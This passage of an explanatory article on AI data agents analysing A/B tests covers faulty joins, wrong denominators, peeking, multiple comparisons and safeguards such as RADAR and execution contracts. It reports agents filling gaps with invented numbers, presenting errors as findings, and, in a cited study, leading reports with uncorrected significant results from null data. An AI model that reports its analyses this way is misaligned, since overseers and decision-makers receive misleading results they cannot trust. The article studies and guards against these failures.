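- Wrong transformation. It joins two logs in a way that duplicates purchases.
- Wrong calculation. It divides by sessions when the team wants a rate per user.
- Wrong output. It returns one overall rate when the team needs one for each group.
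- Fabricated or unsupported data. It fills a gap in the logs with an invented number.

One task was to place two top-five rankings side by side. The agent merged the tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired every row of the first with every row of the second and produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. If the shop merged rankings of the five best-selling products in each group this way, any sales total from the merged table would be five times too high.

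### Four wrong queries in the checkout test

Wrong dates can hide a real effect. Suppose the checkout test began on a Wednesday, but the agent's query counts purchases starting two days earlier, on Monday. In each group, another 3,000 users bought something on Monday or Tuesday and nothing later. The query returns 8,000 buyers in the control group and 8,200 in the treatment group, instead of 5,000 and 5,200. The difference is still 200, but the extra buyers add noise, which raises the p-value from 0.042 to about 0.10. Code can catch this error by checking that no purchase in the data is earlier than the buyer's first view of the page.

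A faulty join can create an effect where none exists. Say each group has 100,000 users, of whom 5,000 spend $50 each, so revenue is $2.50 per user in both. The exposure log has a row for every visit, and buyers average 3.0 visits in the control group and 3.3 in the treatment group. If the agent joins purchases to this log by user ID alone, each purchase appears once per visit. Revenue per user becomes $7.50 and $8.25, a false gain of 10%. The agent can catch the error by comparing totals, since the joined table contains $825,000 of treatment revenue and the order log only $250,000. If it then removes duplicates by keeping one row per user, it loses people's second purchases. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for long data analyses, lists faulty deduplication among the coding mistakes an agent can make after it has understood the task.

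A join can also drop everyone who bought nothing, because an inner join of the page-view and purchase logs keeps only users who appear in both. Suppose each arm has 100,000 users, and 5,000 control users spend $50 each while 5,200 treatment users spend $49 each. Revenue per user rises from $2.50 to about $2.55. After an inner join, the agent divides by buyers only and reports that revenue per user fell from $50 to $49. An SRM test on the joined table wouldn't catch this, because a split of 5,000 to 5,200 has a p-value of about 0.05, far above Microsoft's threshold.

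Sometimes the request is ambiguous. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) tests agents on questions in which "customers" could mean people who registered or people who bought something. In about half of its 400 tasks, no query is correct, and the agent should ask for clarification or decline to answer.

The choice of denominator can reverse a result too. If the new page brings people back more often, the treatment group might have 220,000 sessions and the control group 200,000. Purchases per user could then rise by 4% while purchases per session fall by 5%. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mistake, in which an agent averaged books' average ratings instead of the ratings themselves. In the shop, one user might buy something on their only visit, and another might buy something on one of nine visits. The average of their two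 rates is 56%, but only 20% of their visits led to a purchase.

### Checking each operation against the data

Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR to catch such errors while the agent works. The agent must submit each step as one of eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query. For a query, the agent names the input tables and the result. The system records what each step returned, so it can compare the next step with the information it already has about the data.

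An agent may filter for the country "United States" when the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". RADAR rejects the query and returns the actual values, but only if an earlier step listed every value in the column. If the agent has seen just the first few rows, RADAR lets the query run because the value might occur further down. It also rejects a merge of two multi-row tables without a matching condition, unless the agent explicitly requests every combination. When a query returns no rows, RADAR checks the filters and join keys and reports what it finds, but leaves the decision to the agent because an empty result can be correct.

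RADAR made 289 silent errors on the 1,054 tasks, 29% fewer than DS-STAR with the same model. Turning off RADAR's checks, feedback and automatic repairs raised the number to 377. Leaving the checks on but starting the agent with only basic file information, instead of relevant excerpts, raised it to 409. Starting with relevant excerpts therefore mattered at least as much as having the checks.

Among tasks in which the agent delivered a result, transformation errors fell from 12.4% (about 120 errors) to 3.7% (about 38), but errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% (about 171) to 15.6% (about 161).

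This is probably because a bad merge conflicts with something in the data, while a wrong scope often doesn't. Suppose the shop's order table marks each order as completed, refunded or test. A query that counts all three uses real values and valid keys and returns plenty of rows. Whether a refunded order counts as a purchase depends on what the team means by "purchase", and RADAR leaves that interpretation to the model. The model would also have trouble catching the four wrong queries above, because each one specifies how the tables match and returns rows.

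### A published analysis, run again by an agent

A written plan could settle questions of scope in advance. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Keane, 2026) tested this on a medical study with public data and code. The study followed 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the data but not the paper or the code. It made 27 independent runs: in nine it only proposed research questions, in nine it wrote and carried out an analysis plan, and in nine it carried out a plan the researchers had written.

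In seven of the nine runs where Claude followed its own plan, its main analysis covered 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. Keane traces the missing 184 to a strict inequality, which used "more than" instead of "at least". A similar mistake in an A/B test would be a query for purchases "after June 1" that leaves out the first day. Because most runs contained the same mistake, someone who repeated the analysis to check it would probably have got the same wrong number and taken it as confirmation.

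With the researchers' plan, seven of the eight completed runs analyzed the right number of eyes. The plan also excluded the number of injections from the statistical model and explained why, but Claude often included it anyway. The main estimate was a hazard ratio for how much faster patients with better initial sight reached good vision. Including the number of injections lowered it from 1.43 to between 1.22 and 1.26 in three runs. An agent would make a similar mistake in an A/B test if it adjusted the result for the number of pages users viewed after assignment, because the change being tested can affect that number.

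One faulty run looked better than the original study. Claude split the patients' follow-up periods into too many pieces, producing 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, and the measure of how well the model ranked patients rose from 0.749 to 0.867. Elsewhere in the run, an effect came out backwards, and Claude called it paradoxical in its summary and presented it as a finding.

This was a small pilot with one model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned. Still, it shows that the code may not follow the plan, even when the plan is good. Two of the best plans Claude wrote led to some of the worst results, so Keane recommends that an expert compare the code with the plan.

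### When page views stand in for users

The published eye study also did not account for records from the same patient being related, and neither did Claude's analyses. In A/B tests, this is called a unit-of-analysis error. The company randomizes users, but the analyst treats each page view or session as an independent observation.

Suppose the shop tests whether a new layout changes the share of page views with a product click. Each group has 10,000 users with 10 page views each. The click rate is 10.0% in the control group and 10.3% in the treatment group. An agent that applies the standard error formula for comparing two shares to the 100,000 page views per group gets a standard error of 0.135 percentage points and a p-value of 0.026.

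But some people click a lot and others hardly ever, so ten views by one person contain less information than one view by each of ten people. The within-user correlation, written ρ, measures how alike one person's views are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than views by different people, and 1 if they are all the same. If each user has m views, the true variance of the click rate is larger than the formula's by a factor of

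1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 10 views and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The true standard error is about 0.226 percentage points, which is √2.8, or 1.67, times the agent's figure. The p-value is then 0.18, so there is little evidence that the layout had any effect.

This error also raises the false positive rate. The agent declares a difference significant when it is at least 1.96 times the standard error the agent calculated, which is only 1.96 / 1.67 = 1.17 times the true standard error. When a change has no effect, chance produces a difference at least that large in about 24% of tests, instead of the intended 5%. With 100 views per user and the same correlation, the rate would be about 67%. Running the test longer can make the problem worse, because each user accumulates more views.

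For many metrics, such as purchases or spending, the remedy is to calculate a total for each user, so that every user contributes one number, and compare the averages. This doesn't quite work for a click rate per page view. Averaging each user's own rate produces a different metric, because it gives a person with two views the same weight as a person with 200.

To keep the original metric, an analyst can use clustered standard errors, which leave the data as page views but group them by user when estimating the noise. The delta method does a similar job from two totals per user. Let Y be a user's clicks, X the user's page views, and R the group's total clicks divided by its total views. With n users in the group, the variance of R is approximately

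variance of (Y − R × X) across users / (n × (average X)²).

In the shop's control group, where everyone has 10 views, the number of clicks per user has a variance of 10 × 0.09 × 2.8 = 2.52. The formula gives 2.52 / (10,000 × 10²) = 0.00000252, which is 2.8 times the 0.0000009 that the agent would get from page views alone. The formula also accounts for differences in the number of views per user. In large samples, clustered errors and the delta method give nearly the same answer.

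No one knows how often agents make this mistake in A/B tests. They may be able to avoid it if asked to. In Keane's pilot, Claude didn't test its models' assumptions in any of the original runs, but it did in 17 of 18 runs when the researchers told it to. A company could go further and build a fixed tool that requires the unit of randomization as an input and calculates the right standard error.

### Bad data from a working tool

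An agent can also write the correct query and get bad data back. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agent setups by changing one tool response at a time. In 40 of its 120 scenarios, the tool returned data that was out of date, contradictory, about a different question, or empty without an error message. The best setup handled 29 of the 40 correctly, and the weakest handled 13. When asked for India's current population, three of the five presented the 2011 census figure as the latest.

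In the shop's test, an agent might query the crash log before the day's data have loaded. It gets no rows and reports that the new page caused no crashes, so the guardrail metric appears to pass even though the agent checked no data.

Mazumder and Lia also tried several fixes on the weakest agent. Automatic retries raised its score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, but its score on out-of-date data stayed at 3 or 4 with every fix. Retries didn't help there because they start when a tool reports a failure, and a tool that returns old data doesn't report one. The test had only ten scenarios for each fault, and the weakest model, Llama 3.3, is old. Ordinary code can check for out-of-date data by comparing the date of the newest row with the end of the reporting period.

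### Current scores on questions about company data

Models are quickly getting better at data analysis. *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis*, published in November 2026 by the analytics software company Plotly, reports that no model earned an A on its 43-question exam until July 2026. By November, four models had passed all 43 questions.

Scores are lower when the questions are vague or the data messy. *Introducing DataBench*, from Hex, another analytics vendor, tested models on 100 tasks in an invented company's database. Claude Fable 5 scored 85 and was the only model that consistently did better when it spent more effort on a task. Models averaged 75% on direct questions but 54% on traps, where an obvious answer is wrong. One direct question is how order volume and value are changing in each sales channel. To answer it, an agent has to choose between two timestamps, keep canceled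 orders because the company's convention includes them, combine two names for the same channel, and pick one of five columns that could mean revenue. Getting any of these wrong would not cause an error message.

*The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) tested 28 models on 201 questions based on ones that employees of the database vendor ClickHouse had asked its agent. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 76.6% correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model in Yan and colleagues' main tests, answered 65.7%. Only four models ever failed because a query wouldn't run. For most models, a wrong plan caused over half of the failures. ClickHouse had no verified answers, so it treated an answer as correct if at least two of three models agreed on it. Brown acknowledges that the models may sometimes agree on a wrong answer, as Claude's runs did in the eye study.

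Ma and colleagues tested agents on 104 data questions, which they made harder by spreading the data over several databases and corrupting some of it. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, answered 57% correctly on the first try. One agent searched patient records for "MALE", which also matches "FEMALE", so it mislabeled patients. A filter for "web" users in an A/B test could match "mobile web" in the same way.

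A model can get harder statistical tasks right and still make mistakes on easier ones. For *Trusting your LLM* (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026), the research organization Mathematica gave models 35 tasks using US census survey data. When it could run code, ChatGPT 5.1 got every causal inference task right but not every population estimate. Accuracy on descriptive tasks ranged from 75% to 92% across the models.

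*OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* (Kerner, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched a data agent in September 2026 without a published benchmark. A company that wants to know how often such an agent misanalyzes its experiments has to test the agent on its own data, for instance by planting known errors.

### Fixing the definitions before the query runs

A semantic layer can prevent wrong joins and denominators because the agent doesn't write them. People define each metric once, including its tables and formula, and the agent only chooses a metric and how to break it down. *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) compared this with free-form queries on 11 questions, each asked 20 times. Two models got 98% and 100% right with the semantic layer, and 90% and 84% when they wrote their own SQL. If the layer doesn't cover a question, the user gets an error message instead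 of a plausible number.

Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. They had extended the definitions to cover those 11 questions, which a company can't do for questions nobody has asked yet. With a semantic layer, as with Meta's fixed tools, an agent can still choose the wrong metric.

For other questions, *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* proposes an execution contract, a short record of what the agent intends to compute, which it writes before the query. For the shop's test, it might look like this:

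| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Population | All users who saw the checkout page during the test, without bots |
| Unit | One row per user |
| Join | By user ID, keeping users with no purchases |
| Time window | From each user's first view of the page to the end of the test |
| Numerator | Users with at least one purchase |
| Denominator | All users in the population |

Writing a contract does little by itself to make the agent more accurate. In a test of a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 100 database questions, correct answers rose only from 20 to 24. With or without a contract, 11 of the correct answers rested on a computation that failed the validity checks, for example because a wrong filter happened to give the right result. These figures are uncertain, because Ma and colleagues cite an error rate of 52.8% in the benchmark's annotations.

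The contract is more useful for checking the query. Code can confirm that the final table has one row per user, that its revenue matches the order log for the same users and dates, and that no purchase comes before the buyer's first view of the page. Someone on the team still has to check that the population and the denominator match the question, preferably before anyone has seen the result.

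## Optimizely's dashboard: checking results before the test is over

A correct query can still give a misleading p-value if the team runs it every day and ends the test as soon as the result looks good. Statisticians call this peeking. An ordinary p-value is valid for only one look, at a time the team chose beforehand.

Optimizely, a company that sells A/B testing software, used to make peeking easy. *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) describes its dashboard as it was in 2014. Customers could log in at any time and see the "chance to beat the baseline" and a chart of how it had changed since the test began. This number was one minus the p-value of an ordinary one-sided test. The dashboard labeled the new version a winner at 95% and a loser at 5%. Customers didn't have to set an end date, so they could stop the test whenever they liked.

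*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) shows a chart of this kind from an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version. The line rises above 95% during the test, so a customer watching it could have stopped early and declared a winner.

Optimizely replaced its statistical methods in January 2015. In *The story behind our Stats Engine*, Pekelis (2015) explains that the industry had tried to teach people not to peek at results before a test was over, and that the company had decided "it's time statistics, not customers, change".

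### Why repeated looks cause false positives

Suppose the shop's new checkout page has no effect. If the team checks the results once, using a threshold of 0.05, it will get a false positive in 5% of tests. If it checks several times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the false positive rate is about 8% with two checks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty.

Checking results repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive because z, the difference divided by its standard error, drifts up and down as users arrive. Sometimes it passes 1.96 on day four and falls back below it by day ten. A team that checks every day stops on day four and declares a winner, while a team that checks only on day ten never sees the crossing. If z is below the threshold at a daily check, the test continues, and random variation may still push z above it at a later one.

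If the looks were independent, five of them would give a false positive rate of 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The actual rate is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so consecutive results tend to be similar. But the rate keeps rising with more looks, and Johari and colleagues note that someone who never stops checking is certain to get a significant result eventually.

Pekelis simulated millions of A/A tests with 5,000 visitors. When he checked after every visitor, 57% of the tests were significant at some point. Checking every 500 visitors gave 26%, and every 1,000 gave 20%. The last two figures are close to the calculated rates for twenty and ten checks, which is how many there would be if he meant 5,000 visitors in each group.

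Extending a test after seeing the result also raises the false positive rate, although it can seem cautious. Suppose the shop's test ends on schedule with a p-value of 0.12, and the team doubles its length and tests all the data again. A team that always does this after a nonsignificant result is running a test with two looks, so its false positive rate is 8.3%. If it extends only when the p-value is between 0.05 and 0.20, the rate is still about 6.8%. Some Optimizely customers used a sample size calculator during the test to see whether it had run long enough. Pekelis found that this left the error rate at around 25%.

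### Fixed end dates and planned looks

The simplest remedy is to set an end date in advance and wait until then to decide. In *Product Experimentation Pitfalls, Post #3*, Noronha describes how hard this was early in his career, before he managed products at Optimizely. A data scientist told his team to test a redesigned search page for three weeks without looking at the results. After four days they looked anyway and saw large gains and losses. His boss stopped the test, and the team spent two weeks trying to explain differences that were due to chance. They had also compared four variants on 25 metrics, which would have produced some flukes even without peeking.

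Teams do have to watch for serious harm during a test, because they can't leave a crash unfixed for three weeks. Stopping a test for harm can't lead a team to launch a useless change, but checking guardrail metrics repeatedly makes false alarms like this one more likely. To set a fixed end date, the team also has to guess the size of the effect. The test runs longer than necessary if the guess is too small, and may miss the effect if the guess is too large.

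A group-sequential test, a method from medical trials, allows a few planned looks. The team divides the 5% allowance for false positives among them and uses a stricter threshold at each. The table shows two common ways to do this for five looks at the shop's test:

| Look | Users per group | Equal thresholds (Pocock) | Rising thresholds (O'Brien–Fleming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
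| 2 | 40,000 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60,000 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

With equal thresholds, the first look uses 1.6 percentage points of the 5% allowed false-positive rate. Each later look uses the probability that the result first becomes significant at that look, and the five amounts add up to 5 points. The O'Brien–Fleming thresholds leave most of the allowance for the end, so only a very large effect stops the test early. The shop's final p-value of 0.042 would narrowly miss the last O'Brien–Fleming threshold.

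To keep 80% power, the shop would have to plan for about 3% more users with the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds and 23% more with equal thresholds, though the test would often stop before reaching that number. If the team can't say in advance when it will check the results, it can use a spending function, which sets how much of the false-positive allowance it can use by the time a given share of the planned users has arrived.

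### P-values that remain valid at every look

Optimizely's customers looked at their results whenever they wanted and often had no planned sample size, so Johari and colleagues developed always-valid p-values. If a change has no effect, the probability that its always-valid p-value is 0.05 or lower when the customer stops the test is at most 5%, whatever the reason for stopping. The same holds for every other threshold.

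*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical methods, explains the idea with a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. She starts with $1, and if the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair and no strategy for quitting can raise her expected wealth above $1. If she plans to quit when she has $20, her chance of getting there is then at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would put her expected wealth above $1. So if her wealth ever reaches $20, the result is significant at the 5% level, no matter how often anyone checked.

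In an A/B test, a likelihood ratio takes the place of her wealth. It is the probability of the data if the change has a certain effect, divided by their probability if it has none. Nobody knows the true effect, so the mixture sequential probability ratio test (mSPRT) averages this ratio over many possible effects. Johari and colleagues write the average as

Λ = ∫ (likelihood of the data with effect θ / likelihood with no effect) dH(θ),

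where H sets the weight of each possible effect θ. Let d be the observed difference and V the square of its standard error. If H is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, then in large samples

Λ = √(V / (V + τ²)) × exp(d²τ² / (2V(V + τ²))).

The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the highest Λ so far, or 1 if Λ has never been above 1.

In the shop's original test, d is 0.2 percentage points and V is 0.0984², or 0.00968. If the team expects typical effects of about 0.2 points, it can set τ to 0.2. Then Λ is 0.441 × 5.28, or about 2.3. If Λ was never higher earlier in the test, the always-valid p-value is 0.43, compared with 0.042 for the ordinary test.

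With 100,000 users per group, the shop would need a difference of about 0.30 points for a significant result, compared with 0.19 in a test with one look. If the difference stayed at 0.2 points, the result would become significant at about 220,000 users per group instead of 93,000.

Johari and colleagues compared the sequential test with the ordinary test using data from over 40,000 customer experiments. When the planned effect size matched the real one, the sequential test was sometimes shorter but could also take two to three times as many users. Pekelis reports that the sequential test is 60% slower on average in this case. When the planned size was off by 30% or 50%, which Johari and colleagues consider quite likely in practice, the sequential test was typically much shorter.

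He also reanalyzed 48,000 old experiments with the new system, which declared a winner or loser in 22% of them, compared with 36% under the ordinary test. Most of the results that disappeared came from tests too small to be reliable. Johari advised Optimizely and his two coauthors worked there, so the company had an interest in these comparisons.

Always-valid p-values correct only for repeated looks over time. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) points out that they don't correct for searching in many places, such as different metrics. They also can't make the first few days representative. Training material for Optimizely's *Stats Engine* still recommends running a test for at least one full business cycle, because the mix of visitors varies.

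### Whether Bayesian monitoring avoids the problem

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which sets how probable each effect size is before the test, and updates it with the data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) summarizes the argument that peeking is harmless in such an analysis because the updated probabilities depend only on the prior and the data, not on why the test was stopped.

*Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a proof that if a team stops an A/B test when the odds that the change has an effect reach K to 1, at most one in K + 1 of its discoveries is false. At odds of 19 to 1, at most 5% are false.

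The guarantee depends on the prior being right. Suppose the shop's prior gives each new page an even chance of having an effect, but only one page in ten has one. The prior odds are then nine times too high, so calculated odds of 19 to 1 should be about 2 to 1, and almost a third of the discoveries would be false.

Some analyses estimate only which version is better and use a flat prior, which treats all effect sizes as equally likely. In a large test, the probability that the new page is better is then one minus the one-sided p-value, which is the number Optimizely's old dashboard showed. If the page has no effect and the team looks ten times, this probability will be above 97.5% or below 2.5% on at least one look in 19% of tests.

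*Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* contrasts this with an analysis that includes the possibility of no effect. If there is no effect, the evidence for no effect grows as data arrive, and someone who waits for the opposite result will probably never see it. The mSPRT's Λ also compares an effect with no effect, so it can serve both as Bayesian evidence and as the basis for an always-valid p-value. Georgiev (2024), in *The frequentist vs Bayesian split in online experimentation*, criticizes software companies that responded to peeking by adopting measures with no guaranteed error rate.

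### How often people stop at significance

Studies of human experimenters have produced conflicting results. Berman and colleagues examined 2,101 tests that customers started on Optimizely in April 2014, before the change. Their data showed each day's result and whether the customer stopped the test that day. The dashboard rounded its percentages, so it was practically random whether a test near the threshold showed 89% or 90%. A jump in the stopping rate at 90% would therefore mean that customers were reacting to the displayed number.

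They found such a jump and estimated that 57% of customers whose tests came close to 90% confidence were peeking in this way. They calculated that, among these customers, peeking raised the share of significant results that were false from 33% to 42%. A revised version, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (2018), estimates that 73% of customers peeked and that the share of false results rose from 33% to 40%.

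The evidence for the jump is uneven. Berman and colleagues compared results within 15 different distances of the 90% threshold, fitting both straight lines and curves. Only 9 of the 29 estimates were significant, even at the lenient 0.10 level. The researchers argue that this is reasonable because straight lines suit narrow ranges and curves suit wide ones. A 2019 blog post, *Study of p hacking optional stopping seems p hacked*, objects that the study itself seems p-hacked.

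*A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020) examined 2,482 tests by 245 firms on another platform and reached a different conclusion. That platform's dashboard also highlighted results at 95% confidence. If firms had stopped tests as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05, the final p-values should have shown a surplus just under 0.05, but they didn't. The published version, *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, examined 2,270 tests at several thresholds and again found essentially no evidence of p-hacking.

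The method in the 2020 paper could have missed a small amount of peeking. In simulations, it had a 95% chance of detecting peeking if firms intended to stop at significance in 30% of tests, but only about a 20% chance if they intended to in 10%. Peeking would also be harder to detect if a firm waited several days after a result crossed the threshold before stopping the test.

Another difference is that all the e-commerce firms paid for their software, while Optimizely had a free version for at least part of the period. The e-commerce study also looked mainly at purchases, while Berman and colleagues looked at whether visitors clicked anywhere on the page. A false result about purchases costs a firm more money, so the e-commerce firms may have been more careful. Together, the studies suggest that peeking is common in some settings and rare in others, so a company should check its own past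 tests before assuming either.

### Agents that look every day

An agent can check a test far more often than an analyst would. Meta's morning report, for example, would give a team ten looks at a ten-day test. This is harmless if the team waits until day ten regardless of the results. But the false positive rate rises if someone stops the test after the first good report or extends it because the last one is disappointing. Daley and colleagues mention that users can also set the agent to run when an event occurs. An agent set to recommend a launch when the p-value falls below 0.05 would automate peeking.

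An agent that starts a new session may also not know about earlier looks at a test. Suppose the shop has checked its test every morning, and on day six a manager opens a new chat and asks whether the checkout page has won. The agent gets a p-value of 0.04 and answers that the improvement is significant, just as it would if the shop had planned a six-day test with one look. If the p-value were 0.08, the agent might suggest running the test for another week, which sounds careful but would be an unplanned extension.

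No published study appears to have measured how often models peek. The closest is *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), in which eleven models tried different adjustments when analyzing experiments with no effect. They reported significant results in 9.6% to 12.5% of cases instead of the expected 5%. The models had all the data from the start, so the study measured searching among analyses rather than peeking. To measure peeking, researchers would have to release the data day by day and let the model decide when to stop.

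Telling an agent when to stop may not be enough. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely stopped searching for information when they judged the results useless. Deciding when to end an experiment is a different task, but the platform can enforce that decision in code.

The platform should store the end date, the permitted looks and the threshold for each before the test starts, and it should count every look by a person or an agent. On day six of the shop's test, the results tool would return the group sizes, the crash rate and the date of the decision. It would have to withhold both the p-value and the number of buyers in each group, because an agent could calculate the p-value from those counts. The agent also shouldn't be able to get the withheld numbers by querying the source tables.

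If the shop wants daily results, the tool can return always-valid p-values instead. These also let the shop extend the test, but it has to choose them before the test starts. If it switches after a disappointing result on day ten, it has already used its full 5% allowance for false positives on the ordinary test, and the second method adds to that risk.

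## Agents searching data that contain no effect: multiple comparisons

If the shop's new checkout page has no effect, checking one metric ten times during the test gives a 19% chance of a false positive. Checking 20 metrics once each gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the metrics are independent. Each metric has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant difference, so the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Half of false positives look like improvements, so the shop has about a 40% chance of finding at least one metric that the page seems to have improved.

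Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. Splitting the data into segments quickly adds comparisons. Testing 20 metrics in each of ten countries makes 200, and about ten of them will be significant by chance. The risk of at least one false positive is lower when metrics move together, as purchases and revenue do. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, simulated eight metrics with no effect. At least one was significant in 34% of runs when the metrics were independent, but in only 9% when they were very strongly correlated.

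### Two corrections for five p-values

Suppose the shop tests five metrics and gets the p-values below. Without a correction, four of them are significant.

| Metric | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per order | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Coupon use | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Page views | 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Purchases | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
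| Returns | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so every p-value has to be 0.01 or lower. Only items per order passes.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values and gives each a threshold according to its rank: one fifth of 0.05 for the smallest, two fifths for the next, and so on. The analyst finds the largest p-value that doesn't exceed its threshold and keeps that result and all those above it in the table. Here that p-value is 0.04, which equals its threshold, so four metrics remain significant.

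Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false positive among the five metrics at 5% or less. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. A company that screens 1,000 ideas and picks 50 for further testing may accept a few false positives among the 50. But a launch decision is usually based on one test, and a single false positive can lead the company to launch a useless page. Schultzberg, who works on Spotify's experimentation platform, therefore recommends Bonferroni for launches.

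Schultzberg applied a launch rule to the results of 1,296 Spotify experiments. The rule approved 32.3% of the changes without a correction for multiple comparisons, 28.0% with Benjamini–Hochberg and 23.1% with Bonferroni. The true effects are unknown, so we can't tell how many of the extra launches would have been mistakes.

Spotify's rule approves a launch if at least one success metric improves and every guardrail metric passes. Under this rule, a team only has to divide its significance threshold by the number of success metrics, because each one adds a chance of approving the launch by luck, while an additional guardrail can only block it. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, the threshold is 0.05 / 2 = 0.025, not 0.05 / 12 = 0.004. A guardrail test can still wrongly pass a page that causes crashes, but adding other guardrails doesn't make this more likely.

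Guardrails can cause the opposite problem by blocking good changes. Schultzberg and colleagues warn that a test planned without regard to the number of guardrails may have far too little power. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrail tests, it will pass all ten only 11% of the time.

More success metrics also require a longer test. With Bonferroni and 80% power for each metric, the shop needs 21% more users for two success metrics than for one, and 90% more for twenty. A team can plan for this only if it knows in advance which metrics it will test, which it doesn't when an agent chooses the tests while exploring the data.

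### A request for one compelling finding

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured what happens when agents explore data that contain no effect. They simulated 100 randomized trials of an invented employment program. Each trial had 2,000 participants across four sites, and half the participants at each site got the program. The program had no effect on any of the nine outcomes in the data, which included employment, earnings and psychological distress, each recorded after 6 and 12 months.

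The researchers fixed the general statistical method but let the agent choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the group of participants and the characteristics to adjust for. They told the agent in the prompt that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. They encouraged it to compare outcomes and groups, and asked it to explain its choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, but they didn't ask for a significant result.

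Four agents each analyzed the 100 datasets. The last three columns cover only the reports whose main finding was significant:

| Agent | Main finding significant | Median number of tests stated | Corrected p-value in the opening | No concrete reason for doubt in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 7% | 31% |
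| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 10% | 35% |

Significant results are easy to find in a search this large. With 90 independent tests and no effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 99%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the most tests but led with a significant result least often, so it must often have had significant results that it did not lead with.

The agents' calculations were sound. In a related experiment, the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's saved analysis programs on new datasets with no effect. The programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The false positives came from choosing an analysis after seeing the results, so a reviewer who checked the code of the chosen analysis would find nothing wrong with it.

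The rates of 54% to 98% include reports that warned readers clearly. In 65% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's significant reports and 54% of Claude Opus 5.5's, the opening said that the finding failed, for example because it didn't survive a correction. About a quarter of all reports from each Claude model opened with a significant finding and no such statement, compared with about 72% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 97% for GPT-6-Luna. So the Claude models would mislead a manager who reads the first paragraph much less often. But a dashboard that uses only the p-value would show a significant result in 54% to 98% of cases, because the agents always returned the uncorrected number.

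Agents might behave unusually on simulated data, so Gunsilius and colleagues also used data from three published studies: a workplace wellness program, a financial information video for working mothers and a consumer survey. They shuffled the treatment labels in the first two and added an invented treatment to the third, so that any effect an agent reported would be false. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding in 97% of 102 datasets.

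### Why the agents' own corrections fail

The agents often noticed the multiple-comparisons problem. Three of the four applied a correction somewhere in nearly all their reports of a significant effect, and the fourth, GPT-6-Luna, did so in 58%. These corrections don't guarantee the intended error rate, because each agent counted only the tests it ran, which it had chosen after looking at the data.

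Suppose the shop's agent charts 20 independent metrics and tests only the three that differ most between the groups. It applies a Bonferroni correction for three tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05 / 3 = 0.017. This correction is too weak because the agent chose the three most extreme metrics out of 20. If the page has no effect, the chance that at least one of the 20 has a p-value below 0.017 is 1 − 0.983²⁰, or about 29%. Dividing 0.05 by 20 instead would bring that chance back to about 5%.

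Here the number of comparisons to correct for is clear, because the agent started with 20 charts. In an open search, it may be impossible to know. An agent that sees a promising result for purchases may then test purchases by country, but a promising result for returns would have led it to test returns by product. A valid correction has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported, whatever the data showed, including analyses it never ran.

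GPT-6.1-Sol analyzed real data from a 1994 study of minimum wages and employment in fast-food restaurants. It counted 26 analyses and corrected for them with Holm's method, a less strict alternative to Bonferroni, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In reruns on random subsets of the restaurants, the number of tests it reported ranged from 6 to 194, and in at least a quarter of the reruns it chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26. Correcting for those 26 therefore couldn't guarantee control of the false positive rate, although it was enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

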